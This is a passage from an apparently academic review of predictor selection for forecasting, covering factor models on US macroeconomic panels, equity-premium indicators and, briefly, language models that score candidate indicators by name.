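Döring and colleagues could test their result on another year of sales, from May 2022 to April 2023, which was already over when they downloaded the Eurostat data at the end of September 2023. They could keep the 12 sets that forward selection chose, refit the models on data up to April 2022, and forecast the later year once. If error were still 63% lower with SARIMAX, the objection about the test year would be much weaker.

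A full rerun would keep the original test year out of the search. With 64 months, the first 40 could be the initial training data. Forecast origins from the end of April 2019 to the end of April 2020 would give 13 forecasts of 12 months each, all ending before the test year. Forward selection would add whichever indicator most reduced the average error over those 13 forecasts and stop when no addition reduced it. The 28-month version would have to be dropped or use a shorter horizon, since holding back even one year leaves 16 months for fitting.

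Smoothing, scaling and any initial screening of the indicators also have to be repeated at each forecast origin, using only the data available by then. Otherwise, the test scores can be too high. In an example from Gogas with 80 observations and 120 predictors of pure noise, choosing the predictors once on all the training data gave a cross-validated score of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.50. Repeating the choice inside each fold gave 0.42.

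The indicator figures should be those that Eurostat had published by each forecast origin. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for rebuilding historical data as they stood at each point in time, without later revisions. Figures downloaded in 2023 differ from those a planner saw in April 2021.

To test manual choice, the company's own staff should list indicators without looking at sales after April 2021, although by now they can hardly forget those figures. The forward search used on the full pool of 48 indicators should then select from the staff's list, with the same limit on how many it can keep. Any difference between the two results would come from what the staff know. The comparison should also include exponential smoothing, which is missing here and was hard to beat in the tyre study, and the SARIMAX model should use far fewer than 62 lags.

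Three products and one year would still be too few. Gogas ran simulations with a strong real signal and 60 test months, and his software, which requires a significant gain over the benchmark, detected the improvement only 36% of the time. With a single test year, even a selection method that worked would probably show no significant gain. The cleaning company's database covers all its product groups, so a rerun could include dozens of products over several test years.

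## Large and pre-screened pools of US macroeconomic series

At the cleaning company, every method involved choosing which of 48 indicators to keep. A forecaster can avoid most of that choice by combining the whole pool into a few weighted averages, called factors, and using those as inputs. Economists who forecast US output and inflation have done this since about 2000. They have several hundred months of data, so a single odd year affects their tests much less. They have also tested whether factors from a smaller, pre-screened pool give better forecasts.

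### From 215 series to two factors

A factor model splits each indicator into a shared part and a part of its own:

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i' F_t + e_{it}$$

Here $x_{it}$ is indicator $i$ in month $t$, after the forecaster has removed any trend and scaled it to mean 0 and variance 1. $F_t$ contains the few factors, such as the state of the business cycle. The loadings $\lambda_i$ describe how the indicator responds to each factor, and the error $e_{it}$ is everything else, such as the effect of a strike in one industry.

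Forecasters can't observe the factors, so they estimate them by principal components. The first component has the largest variance of any weighted sum of the indicators whose squared weights add up to one. The second has the largest variance among those sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For the two rubber price indices with a correlation of 0.95, the first component is in effect their average, and it accounts for 97.5% of their combined variance.

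The forecaster then regresses the target on the estimated factors and its own past:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \hat\alpha + \hat\beta' \hat F_t + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \hat\gamma_j\, y_{t-j+1}$$

The right-hand side needs nothing later than month $t$, so the forecast is ex ante, apart from publication delays and revisions.

Principal components suit a short sales history because they are computed without the sales data, so a series can't gain weight by happening to match the noise in sales, however large the pool is. A firm could estimate the factors from decades of economic data and use its 60 months of sales only for the second equation. By the earlier formula, two factors would then add about 2/57, or 0.035, times the noise variance to the squared error.

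Stock and Watson (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, tested the approach on eight US series, four of real activity and four of prices. They drew factors from 215 monthly series and simulated forecasts from 1970 to 1998, re-estimating everything each month on earlier data. The data were the revised figures of 1999. In a companion paper, *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, they prove that as the numbers of series and months grow, such forecasts approach those made with the true factors.

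The table gives the mean squared error divided by that of an autoregression for two of the eight targets. A ratio of 0.57 means the root mean squared error was about 25% lower than the autoregression's.

| Method | Industrial production: 6, 12, 24 months | Consumer prices: 6, 12, 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Factors, number and lags chosen by the Bayesian criterion | 0.69, 0.57, 0.57 | 0.73, 0.72, 0.74 |
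| Two factors | 0.67, 0.63, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.61 |
| One factor | 0.97, 1.06, 1.12 | 0.71, 0.64, 0.63 |
| Hand-picked leading indicators | 0.70, 0.86, 1.09 | 0.82, 0.79, 0.70 |
| Linear system of output, inflation and interest rates | 1.01, 0.97, 1.01 | 1.04, 0.91, 0.92 |

The fourth row shows a form of expert selection. Stock and Watson used eleven leading indicators for real activity and eight for inflation, drawn from earlier forecasting work. At six months, the indicators forecast industrial production as well as the factors did, and employment better (0.75 against 0.94). At two years, they did worse than the autoregression for all four measures of activity. Stock and Watson think even these results overstate how well the indicators forecast, because researchers had picked them for their performance over the preceding two decades, which overlap with the test period.

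The ratios are less precise than they look. The twelve-month ratio of 0.57 has a standard error of 0.27 because 29 years contain only 29 separate one-year periods.

### When more series make a factor worse

Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, asked whether a forecaster should use every available series. Suppose every series responds equally to a single factor, so that the estimate of the factor is a plain average. With 20 series whose errors are independent and have variance 1, the estimate's error has a variance of 1/20, or 0.050.

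Adding 20 noisier series, with an error variance of 4, raises the variance of the miss to $(20 + 80)/40^2 = 0.0625$. Adding exact copies of ten of the original series instead raises it to $(10 + 4 \times 10)/30^2 = 0.056$, because those ten errors now count double. In both cases, the extra data make the factor less accurate. Real panels contain many near-copies. Of the 147 US series that Boivin and Ng used, 115 had errors that had a correlation above 0.5 with another series' errors.

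An unbalanced pool causes a different problem. If most of the series measure output, the first factors will describe output, and a target that depends on something else will need a later factor. In one simulation, 20 series followed one factor, 20 followed another, and the target depended on the second. A single factor extracted from all 40 series gave a scaled error of 1.07, compared with 0.28 for a single factor extracted from the 20 that followed the second factor. Two factors from all 40 gave 0.30, so most of the extra error came from using too few factors.

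Boivin and Ng then forecast Stock and Watson's eight targets twelve months ahead, from 1971 to 1997. The table gives errors relative to an autoregression with four lags, averaged over the four measures of activity and the four price indices.

| Series behind the factors | Number | Activity | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Without those whose errors most resemble another's | 71 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
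| Also without the second-closest matches | 33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Same rule, using only data available at the time | 33 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| All, with less weight on those with correlated errors | 147 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Prices, money, interest and exchange rates only | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| Output, employment, trade and consumption only | 60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| One factor from each of three groups | 147 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

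They conclude that about 40 pre-screened series often do as well as 147 or better. There is good evidence here that they do as well, but whether they do better depends on the screening rule. The 33-series rule in the third row screened the series using errors from the whole period, including years after the forecast date. With only the data available at the time, the gain for activity nearly disappears and the price forecasts get worse. The rule is also sensitive to the number of factors in the model it first fits to find the correlated errors. With three factors instead of six, the 0.72 becomes 0.94.

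The largest gain came from sorting the series by subject. Factors from the 46 financial and price series lowered the error for activity by 17% compared with all 147, probably because activity's own past values already provided most of what the output series could add. But the same 46 series made price forecasts worse. Boivin and Ng tried four such groupings, and a forecaster in 1971 would have had to guess the right one. Taking one factor from each group requires less foresight, and it lowered the error for activity by 11% but raised it for prices by 5%.

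Other results on pool size are mixed too. Stock and Watson's factors from 215 series usually beat those from the 149 with complete records (0.57 against 0.67 for industrial production at twelve months). For inflation, they had earlier found that a factor from real-activity series alone lowered the squared error by roughly another 10%, but Boivin and Ng's real-activity factors did slightly worse than the full panel.

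### Screening for one target

Boivin and Ng's statistical rules do not use the forecast target. In *Forecasting economic time series using targeted predictors*, Bai and Ng (2008) first screen the series for the target, then draw factors from those that pass. The figures here come from their 2006 draft, which uses 132 monthly series to forecast changes in US inflation from 1970 to 2003.

Bai and Ng screened the series in two ways. The first method regresses the target on its own lags and one candidate, and keeps the candidate if its $t$ statistic exceeds a threshold such as 1.65. It tests each candidate separately, so near-identical series pass together. The second ranks all the series jointly with least angle regression, a stepwise method related to LASSO, and keeps the top 30. Bai and Ng repeated the screening every month using only past data, so the forecast errors are out of sample. The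 table again gives mean squared error relative to an autoregression with four lags.

| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors from all 132 series | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Factors from series with $t$ above 1.65 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Factors from the top 30 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Factors from the top 30, squared series allowed | 1.01 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
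| Top 5 series entered directly | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Top series entered directly, number chosen by the Bayesian criterion | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Ranking the series jointly and then compressing them lowered the forecast error by 4% to 7% at every horizon. Testing series one at a time lowered the error at one month but raised it at the longer horizons. Including squared terms gave the best result at twelve months, with an error 13% below that of the standard factors, but performed poorly at 24 months.

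The smallest gain these tables can show is about 5%. The first row doesn't use a threshold, so it should be the same in every version of the experiment, but at a threshold of 2.58 its figure for 24 months is 0.52 instead of 0.49.

The last two rows show results for selecting individual series without compressing them into factors. Five well-chosen series forecast as accurately as the factors from all 132 up to a year ahead, but much less accurately at two years. When the Bayesian criterion set the number of series, it selected about 13 at twelve months, and the error was 27% higher than with five. The criterion probably selected too many because consecutive twelve-month changes share eleven months.

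The chosen series also kept changing. At the twelve-month horizon, the criterion selected 93% of the candidates in less than a fifth of the months and only three in more than 60%. The most frequent choices were help-wanted advertising, a corporate bond yield and purchasing managers' new orders.

Bai and Ng's one-year-ahead results for industrial production vary greatly by decade. The ratio for factors from all series was 0.25 in the 1970s, 0.85 in the 1980s and 1.06 in the 1990s. For the top five series, it was 0.30, 0.79 and 1.80. A firm that adopted either method in 1990 because of its record would have forecast less accurately over the next ten years than with the autoregression, and the shortfall would have been far larger with the top five series than with the factors.

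### Can the data identify a short list?

If the best predictors keep changing, there may be no short list to find. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, a paper they revised until 2021, tested this with a model in which each coefficient is

$$\beta_i \sim \begin{cases} N(0,\ \sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q. \end{cases}$$

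The parameter $q$ is the share of predictors that matter, and $\gamma$ governs how large their coefficients tend to be. The data determine both $q$ and $\gamma$. A sparse model has a low $q$, while a dense one has a high $q$ and usually many small coefficients. By contrast, a method that can't shrink coefficients can avoid overfitting only by dropping predictors, so it produces a short list whether or not only a few predictors matter.

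In simulations with 100 predictors and 200 observations, the test estimated the share of predictors that mattered fairly well, but it tended to underestimate that share when the predictors explained very little of the target. LASSO kept far too few predictors when all 100 mattered.

For monthly growth in US industrial production, with 130 predictors and 659 months of data up to 2014, the most likely $q$ was about 0.23. That corresponds to about 30 predictors, but the data did not make clear which ones, and none of the 130 was consistently left out. Only one of the study's six datasets, on murder rates in US states, had a clear short list. In that dataset, one of 284 control variables appeared in 65% of the fitted models, and nearly all the others hardly ever appeared. Giannone and colleagues report that their model predicted better out of sample than sparse models in all six datasets.

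The result depends partly on the assumption that the non-zero coefficients follow a bell curve, and *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) examines how sensitive it is to such assumptions. Giannone and colleagues also found that a sparse relationship can look dense in the test if many irrelevant series together mimic a few relevant ones. *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020) describes the evidence for sparsity in the standard US data as mixed.

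To see how a dense relationship affects selection, suppose each of 130 indicators equals the business cycle plus independent noise with the same variance as the cycle, and the target depends only on the cycle. The average of any five indicators then explains 83% of the cycle's variance, the average of any ten explains 91%, and the average of all 130 explains 99%. All of the roughly 286 million possible sets of five are equally good.

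In that situation, no single set of indicators is the right one. An algorithm will still pick five, but its set beats the other 286 million by luck, and a different set will probably do best on next year's data. Five indicators chosen by an expert would work just as well, provided they all follow the cycle. This could be one reason why the tyre manager's keywords made so little difference to LASSO's accuracy. The forecaster gains more by averaging over many sets, much as Kitchen and Monaco did for US GDP, than by searching for the best one.

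I am more cautious about extending this to a single product. Industrial production is a broad aggregate, so I would expect many series to track it. Sales of one machine to one type of customer might well depend on only two or three things.

### Machine learning and the pandemic

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) forecast the full range of possible US unemployment rates one month ahead with neural networks and simpler versions of the same model. Shrinking the coefficients was essential, but nonlinearity added little accuracy. They don't account for data revisions or staggered publication dates. Reviewing earlier work, they note that LASSO predicts about as well as ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients without removing any, but that LASSO's choice of predictors is unstable. When indicators move together strongly, ridge regression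 and factor models give nearly the same forecasts in large samples.

The ranking of inflation forecasting methods changed with the pandemic. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which random forests beat standard benchmarks for the United States. A 2024 replication found that their advantage was smaller in Canada, where another tree-based method did better, and that they forecast US inflation poorly in 2020–2022. One likely reason is that a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't forecast beyond the range of those outcomes, and it has few examples of a surge to average.

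Such periods can decide a whole comparison. If a method misses one month by 30 times its usual error, that month adds as much to the squared error as 900 ordinary months, or 75 years. Researchers handle these periods differently. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) tests 16 factor models on one long period, 1992 to 2023, including the pandemic. *LGB+* (2026) compares factors, ridge regression, random forests and other methods with professional forecasters, and evaluates 2007 to 2019 separately. For some targets, its later test period leaves out the quarters just after the pandemic. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) tests a sparse method for inflation on three separate periods with different economic conditions. Separate figures are more useful to a firm, because an average over calm and crisis years doesn't show how accurate a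 method is in either.

Some studies now combine factors with variable selection. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) examines whether methods that use many indicators could have detected the inflation surge of 2021. It applies LASSO, ridge regression, a random forest and two other methods to about 128 series and eight factors extracted from them, all with four lags. LASSO can therefore select factors, individual series or both.

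### The experts behind the standard panels

In nearly all of these studies, "all series" means all the series on a list that economists had already drawn up. Stock and Watson state that they "judgmentally" selected their 215 series from a somewhat longer list to represent 14 categories. They also used judgement to decide which series to convert to logarithms or to changes. Boivin and Ng point out that there is no correct way to assemble such a panel, and that two researchers using the same estimator on different panels can get different factors.

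Most later work uses FRED-MD, a monthly panel published in 2016 by Michael McCracken and Serena Ng, who also co-wrote both screening studies. It has about 126 series, far fewer than the 1,082 that matched the tyre manager's keywords in the public database it draws on. Researchers also reuse earlier selections of series. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* keeps 105 of the 248 series in the quarterly version of the panel to match the information in an earlier study by Stock and Watson.

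The good results for factors from "all" series therefore come from pools that experts had already screened. They don't show how principal components would perform on the tyre study's full pool of 67,851 unsorted series, where thousands of near-identical regional employment counts could dominate the first few factors. Stock and Watson asked in 2002 whether 500 series would improve on their 215, or whether 100 would do much worse, and said that systematically choosing many series from a very large set was a difficult problem.

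The lists also reflect some hindsight. Stock and Watson's simulated forecasts start in 1970, but they chose the series around 1999, knowing which parts of the economy had mattered in between. Series often need a long unbroken record to be included, too. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, for example, drops five series because too many values are missing. A forecaster in 1970 would have worked from a different list, including series that statistical offices have since discontinued.

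## Indicators of stock returns chosen by financial theory

The economists who assembled the standard US panels wanted broad coverage of the economy. Finance researchers have instead proposed individual indicators for a single target, the equity premium, usually with a theory of why each should work. The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the return on safe short-term government debt. US records go back to 1871, which allows an unusually long test of indicators that experts chose. The premium is also very noisy, averaging 4.85% a year from 1872 to 2005 with a standard deviation of 17.79%.

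### Why theory expects prediction

The dividend–price ratio has the most explicit theory behind it. In a steady state, the Gordon growth formula gives

$$\frac{D}{P} = R - G,$$

where $D/P$ is dividends divided by the share price, $R$ is the expected return and $G$ is the growth rate of dividends. If the ratio is 3% and dividends grow by 4% a year, investors can expect 7%. A higher ratio has to mean higher returns, slower growth or some of both, so it predicts returns unless changes in growth account for all its movement.

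The term spread is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. It tends to be wide around the end of a recession, when nervous investors demand a higher reward for holding shares. A wide spread should therefore precede high returns.

The third example is new stock as a fraction of all the stock and bonds that companies issue. Managers who think their company's stock is overpriced have a reason to sell more of it, so a high fraction should precede low returns. All three theories give the direction of the effect, but only the first also gives its size.

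### Measuring success against the historical average

The univariate benchmark is the average of all past returns. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, compare an indicator's forecasts $\hat r_t$ with that average, $\bar r_t$, using the out-of-sample R squared:

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t-\hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t-\bar r_t)^2}.$$

Both forecasts use only data from before period $t$. The measure resembles the hydrologists' Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, except that its mean contains no later data. In this example, the historical average stays at 5% for simplicity:

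| Year | Actual premium | Squared error of the average | Indicator's forecast | Squared error of the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 225 | 6 | 196 |
| 2 | −10 | 225 | 4 | 196 |
| 3 | 15 | 100 | 3 | 144 |
| 4 | −5 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | | 650 | | 636 |

The out-of-sample R squared is $1 - 636/650$, or 2.2%. If the forecast for year 3 had been 1 instead of 3, the R squared would have been −5.8%, so a slightly worse forecast in one year can change it from positive to negative.

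A useless indicator should score below zero, because the forecaster still has to estimate its coefficient. By the earlier formula, estimating it adds 1/18 of the noise variance after 20 years of annual data and 1/78 after 80 years. Over the 60 years of forecasts in between, the score would average about −2.5%.

### Seventeen indicators and the 1973–75 recession

In *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2007) tested 17 published indicators with the same methods. The indicators include dividend and earnings ratios, interest rates and spreads, inflation, stock-market volatility, share issuance, and the ratio of investment to capital. The longest annual series start in 1872, and all end in 2005. Forecasts for each indicator begin 20 years after its data start.

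Twelve of the 17 indicators had no significant relationship with the annual premium even in-sample, where the regression uses all the years. The table shows R squared in percent for the other five and for two well-known ratios among the twelve.

| Indicator | In-sample, all years | Out-of-sample, all years | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | 0.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
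| Earnings–price ratio | 1.1 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.2 | −1.7 | −29.3 |
| Investment–capital ratio | 6.6 | −1.8 | −18.0 |
| Net share issuance | 8.2 | −5.1 | −8.6 |
| Stock as a share of new issues | 9.2 | 2.0 | −15.3 |
| Consumption–wealth ratio, with hindsight | 15.7 | 16.8 | 7.6 |
| Consumption–wealth ratio, without hindsight | | −4.3 | −12.4 |

Only the share of stock in new issues beat the historical average in forecasts made without hindsight, and it did so because of the recession of 1973–75, when the S&P 500 index fell from 108 to 64 in eleven months. Many of the other indicators also did well in that recession, but none did well on annual forecasts afterwards.

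These scores are slightly too low because Welch and Goyal subtract a penalty for the number of coefficients, although the out-of-sample error already reflects any inaccuracy in estimating them. Without the penalty, the investment–capital ratio also beats the average by a small margin.

The consumption–wealth ratio shows how much hindsight can matter. Its inventors combined consumption, wealth and income using weights estimated on the whole sample. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated the weights each year from past data, the score fell from 16.8% to −4.3%. Publication delays matter too. A monthly version of the indicator had a slightly lower error than the historical average if investors were assumed to see the figures at once, but a higher error under the more realistic assumption of a one-month delay.

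Welch and Goyal also let an algorithm choose from the experts' pool of indicators. Each year it considered every possible combination and picked the one with the lowest forecast errors up to that point. Its score was −22.5%. A regression on all the indicators had the highest in-sample R squared of any model without hindsight, 13.8%, but an out-of-sample score of −139%.

### Twenty-nine newer indicators

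In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 newer indicators from 26 papers, along with the original 17, on data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer indicators no longer had a significant in-sample relationship with the equity premium, and half of the rest forecast it poorly out of sample. That leaves nine or ten at most, and Goyal and colleagues describe only a small number as still performing reasonably well.

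*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, an earlier version with data to 2020, reports results for each of the 46 indicators. Five were significant both in-sample and out of sample in at least one test. Three of those were new: companies' accruals (profits they have booked but not yet received in cash), their cash flows, and growth in consumer spending. Accruals did best, with an out-of-sample R squared of 12% to 17% on annual data.

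The other two were the Treasury bill rate and the investment–capital ratio. The investment–capital ratio had failed the annual test in the first study but now scored 2.3% on quarterly data. The share of stock in new issues, the only indicator that passed in the first study in 2005, now scored below zero, so a forecaster who had kept only that indicator would have chosen the wrong one.

Even these results are biased in favour of the indicators, because the test periods include years that researchers had used to discover them. The cleaning study made a more serious form of this mistake by using the test year to make its choice.

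### Theory as a constraint

Campbell and Thompson replied that nobody would use some of the forecasts these regressions produce. In the early 1930s, for example, the estimated coefficient on the earnings–price ratio was negative, so the regression forecast negative returns when shares were very cheap. An investor who knew the theory would have ignored that forecast.

They therefore added two rules. If a coefficient has the wrong sign, the forecaster uses the historical average instead. If the forecast premium is negative, the forecaster sets it to zero, since investors would not hold risky shares if they expected to earn less than the safe rate. These rules use expertise to limit what the model can do with an indicator, whereas the tyre manager's keywords limited which indicators could enter.

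With monthly data, five of their 12 indicators beat the historical average without the rules, and eight did with them. The rules raised the result for the dividend–price ratio from −0.65% to 0.08%, and for the consumption–wealth ratio from −1.36% to 0.27%.

For valuation ratios, they also let theory set the size of the coefficient. A company that keeps part of its earnings can grow by the retained share times its return on equity (ROE), so the Gordon formula becomes

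$$\hat R = \frac{D}{P} + \left(1-\frac{D}{E}\right)\text{ROE},$$

where $D/E$ is the share of earnings paid out. With a dividend–price ratio of 3%, a payout of one half and an ROE of 8%, the forecast is 3 + 4 = 7%. The forecaster estimates no regression at all. On monthly data, fixing the coefficients in this way improved the score of every valuation ratio they tried, from a range of −0.66% to 0.32% to a range of 0.24% to 0.97%.

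The annual results by period show what the constraints cost and what they protect against. Smoothed earnings are a ten-year average.

| Out-of-sample R squared (%) | 1927–1956 | 1956–1980 | 1980–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio, ordinary regression | 10.0 | 9.5 | −16.2 |
| Same, intercept above 0 and slope between 0 and 1 | 4.5 | 6.0 | −1.4 |
| Same, forecast equal to the ratio itself | 3.7 | 6.9 | −8.0 |
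| Smoothed earnings–price ratio, ordinary regression | 12.5 | 4.9 | −8.9 |
| Same, intercept above 0 and slope between 0 and 1 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Same, forecast equal to the ratio itself | 10.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The limits reduced accuracy somewhat while the indicators worked, but prevented most of the loss of accuracy once the indicators stopped working. The remaining gain after 1980 is small. Fixed coefficients worked badly for the dividend–price ratio in that period, probably because companies had begun to return more cash through share buybacks, which dividends don't include.

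There are reasons to discount these results. Campbell and Thompson describe the expected signs as "estimated over the full sample", so some may come from data a forecaster didn't yet have. Welch and Goyal add that theory gives no clear sign for many indicators. They also found that the second rule works partly because many models' forecasts were too low in the 1980s and 1990s, when returns were high. For one indicator, the relative valuation of high-risk and low-risk stocks, the whole benefit depended on how the rule treated 66 months between 1957 and 1963.

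The two studies' results also differ without constraints. For the dividend–price ratio on annual data, the score is 5.5% in Campbell and Thompson's study and −2.1% in Welch and Goyal's. Their forecasts start in different years, and only Welch and Goyal use logarithms and make the deduction for coefficients. An indicator whose success depends on such choices isn't a safe basis for a forecast.

The evidence can't settle whether 30 years of failure is a sign that the models are unstable, as Welch and Goyal believe. The 2005 draft of Campbell and Thompson's paper, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, shows that an indicator with a real and stable effect can forecast poorly for a long time. If an indicator truly explained 0.43% of the variance in monthly returns, which is the score of smoothed earnings under the two rules, and the forecaster knew its coefficient exactly, it would still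 forecast worse than the historical average in about 27% of 30-year periods. Welch and Goyal answer that an indicator with a stable effect should fail mostly in the early years, when there is little data to estimate its coefficient, whereas these indicators failed late.

An R squared of 0.43% lowers the root mean squared error by only 0.2%. Campbell and Thompson calculate that it could still raise an investor's average return by about a third, partly because the investor would take more risk. The same gain in accuracy would make hardly any difference to a tyre maker.

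The sign rule could help a firm more than an investor, because the firm has less data. In the earlier example with 60 months and a true coefficient of 0.1, the estimate is negative 22% of the time. Setting those negative estimates to zero cuts the added squared error from 0.017 to 0.012 and lowers the break-even correlation from 0.13 to about 0.11. The tyre firm's experts couldn't name a short list of indicators, but they could probably have said whether tyre demand rises or falls with car registrations.

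### Averaging one-indicator forecasts

Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010), in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, accept that single indicators are unreliable and propose fitting a separate regression for each indicator and averaging the forecasts. They report gains over the historical average that are statistically and economically significant and consistent over time.

Averaging forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one forecast is 4 points too high and another is 2 points too low, their squared errors average 10, but the average forecast is only 1 point too high and has a squared error of 1. The average forecast's squared error is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual forecasts, though it can be larger than that of the best one.

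It also shrinks the coefficients. With 30 indicators, each one's coefficient counts for only a thirtieth of its estimated value in the combined forecast. Consider the earlier firm with 60 months of data and 30 independent indicators that each have a true coefficient of 0.1. Its expected squared error was 1.30 with no indicators, 1.44 with ten of them and 2.03 with all 30 in one regression. Averaging 30 one-indicator forecasts gives

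$$1 + 30\left(0.1\times\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{30}\times\tfrac{1.29}{58} = 1.28.$$

The second term is the signal that the average leaves out, and the third is the estimation error, which is now almost zero. Averaging is the only one of these methods that beats ignoring the indicators, although the gain is tiny. The gain would be larger if the indicators moved together, because each regression would then capture part of what the others measure. A factor model uses the same overlap by averaging the indicators themselves.

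The single large regression is still risky with more history. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) uses the updated data set, which has 39 monthly indicators and almost 1,200 months. By the formula for estimation error, 39 inputs would add error equal to 3.4% of the noise variance even if every series were complete, while the best monthly score that Campbell and Thompson report for their full test period is 0.97%.

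Simple averages have done less well on later data. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 13 indicators from 1996 to 2019. One month ahead, equal weights and weights chosen to minimise past errors both did worse than the historical average in at least some tests. A mixture of the two always beat the historical average, with an R squared of up to 5.4%. At three and six months, no method was clearly best. When they extended the data to December 2024, the mixture still worked one month ahead, but the gains were generally smaller.

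The 5.4% figure is doubtful. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, it would raise an investor's average return roughly sixfold if there were no limits on borrowing, and they warn that regressions this profitable are probably spurious. It is also the highest figure from several ways of splitting the sample.

Feng and colleagues explain that no weights can give a lower error variance than equal weights if the sum of a forecast's error variance and its error covariances with the other forecasts is the same for every forecast. Their data come close to this condition at short horizons, where noise dominates. At 12 and 24 months the forecasts differ more, and estimated weights do better.

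*Forecast combination in the frequency domain* (Faria and Verona, 2024) combines forecasts separately for fast and slow movements and reports markedly better results than the standard average of forecasts for both the equity premium and GDP growth. A flexible model can produce forecasts close to the historical average without anyone noticing, so *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) checks how closely a portfolio based on a large nonlinear model follows one based on that average.

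### Why indicators fade

The equity premium gives only one return per month. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, had far more data because they studied which individual stocks do better than others. They compared about 200 published predictors with those found by an automatic search, which went through 29,000 accounting ratios and kept any with a $t$ statistic above 2 in the same years. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the stocks it ranked highest and selling those it ranked lowest.

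After the original sample ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their return and the automatically chosen ones kept 51%. Published predictors explained as a reward for risk did no better than those found by the search, and if anything slightly worse. The search also found many of the same themes as the researchers, such as investment and share issuance, using data from decades before the papers appeared. This is the closest thing in finance to a direct comparison between experts and an algorithm, but the algorithm had decades of records on at least a thousand companies a year, which no sales forecaster has.

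Chance explains some of the fading, since researchers looking for publishable results pick indicators that worked by luck, just as a computer search does. But it can't explain all of it, because the strongest themes that Chen and colleagues found in data from 1963 to 1980 did not weaken on average between 1981 and 2004.

After 2004, the returns to these indicators fell to about 40% of their original level. Chen and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier research: the rise of the internet, and investors learning from academic papers. If a paper shows that certain shares are too cheap, readers buy them, the price rises and later returns fall. But returns to the automatically chosen ratios fell just as much, although nobody had published most of those ratios. This may be because they overlap with published themes, since traders who act on one investment ratio also affect the returns to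 similar ones.

A change in the economy or in company behaviour fits much of the equity-premium record better than trading on published research does. The book-to-market ratio forecast well until the 1973–75 recession and badly from 1975 to 2000, but the papers that proposed it as a predictor of the whole market date from 1997 and 1998. Other indicators were affected by changes of this kind. Share buybacks changed the meaning of the dividend–price ratio, and interest rates began to behave differently in 1951, when the Federal Reserve and the Treasury agreed to change how they managed rates.

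Competition among traders keeps stock returns hard to predict, but sales usually don't depend on whether someone can forecast them. Drivers replace worn tyres whether or not someone has noticed that registrations lead tyre sales. There are exceptions, such as when a firm forecasts the price of rubber, which investors trade, or cuts its own prices whenever its forecast is weak. In general, though, the poor record of expert indicators in the stock market is weak evidence against expert indicators of sales.

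Chance findings are a bigger danger in forecasting sales than in forecasting stock returns, because sales histories are shorter and the pools of candidate indicators can be far larger. Economic change can also weaken indicators of sales. Car registrations could lose their link with tyre sales if people drove less or tyres lasted longer, just as dividends lost some of their link with stock returns. The book-to-market ratio forecast returns well for more than 30 years before it failed, and a firm with only 60 months of sales data is far less likely to tell a lasting relationship from a temporary one.

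## Language models and pretrained forecasters as selectors

A model trained on other data might supply some of the knowledge that a short sales history lacks. A language model can rate indicators by their names and descriptions, as an expert would. A forecaster pretrained on millions of time series can take the indicators' values as extra inputs and weight them by how they moved with the target in the past.

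### Scoring indicators by name

Selection by a language model takes four steps:

1. Write a prompt that describes the target, the forecast horizon and one candidate indicator.
2. Ask for a score between 0 and 1 for how useful the indicator should be.
3. Repeat this for every candidate.
4. Keep the candidates with the highest scores, or pass the scores on to a statistical method.

In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave language models only the names of the inputs and a description of the task. For example, a model would score "blood pressure" as a predictor of "heart failure". The models' selections rivalled those of LASSO, even without the training data. *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection* (2024) adds to the prompts an explanation of how the data came about and what each input measures, and keeps the top 30% of inputs.

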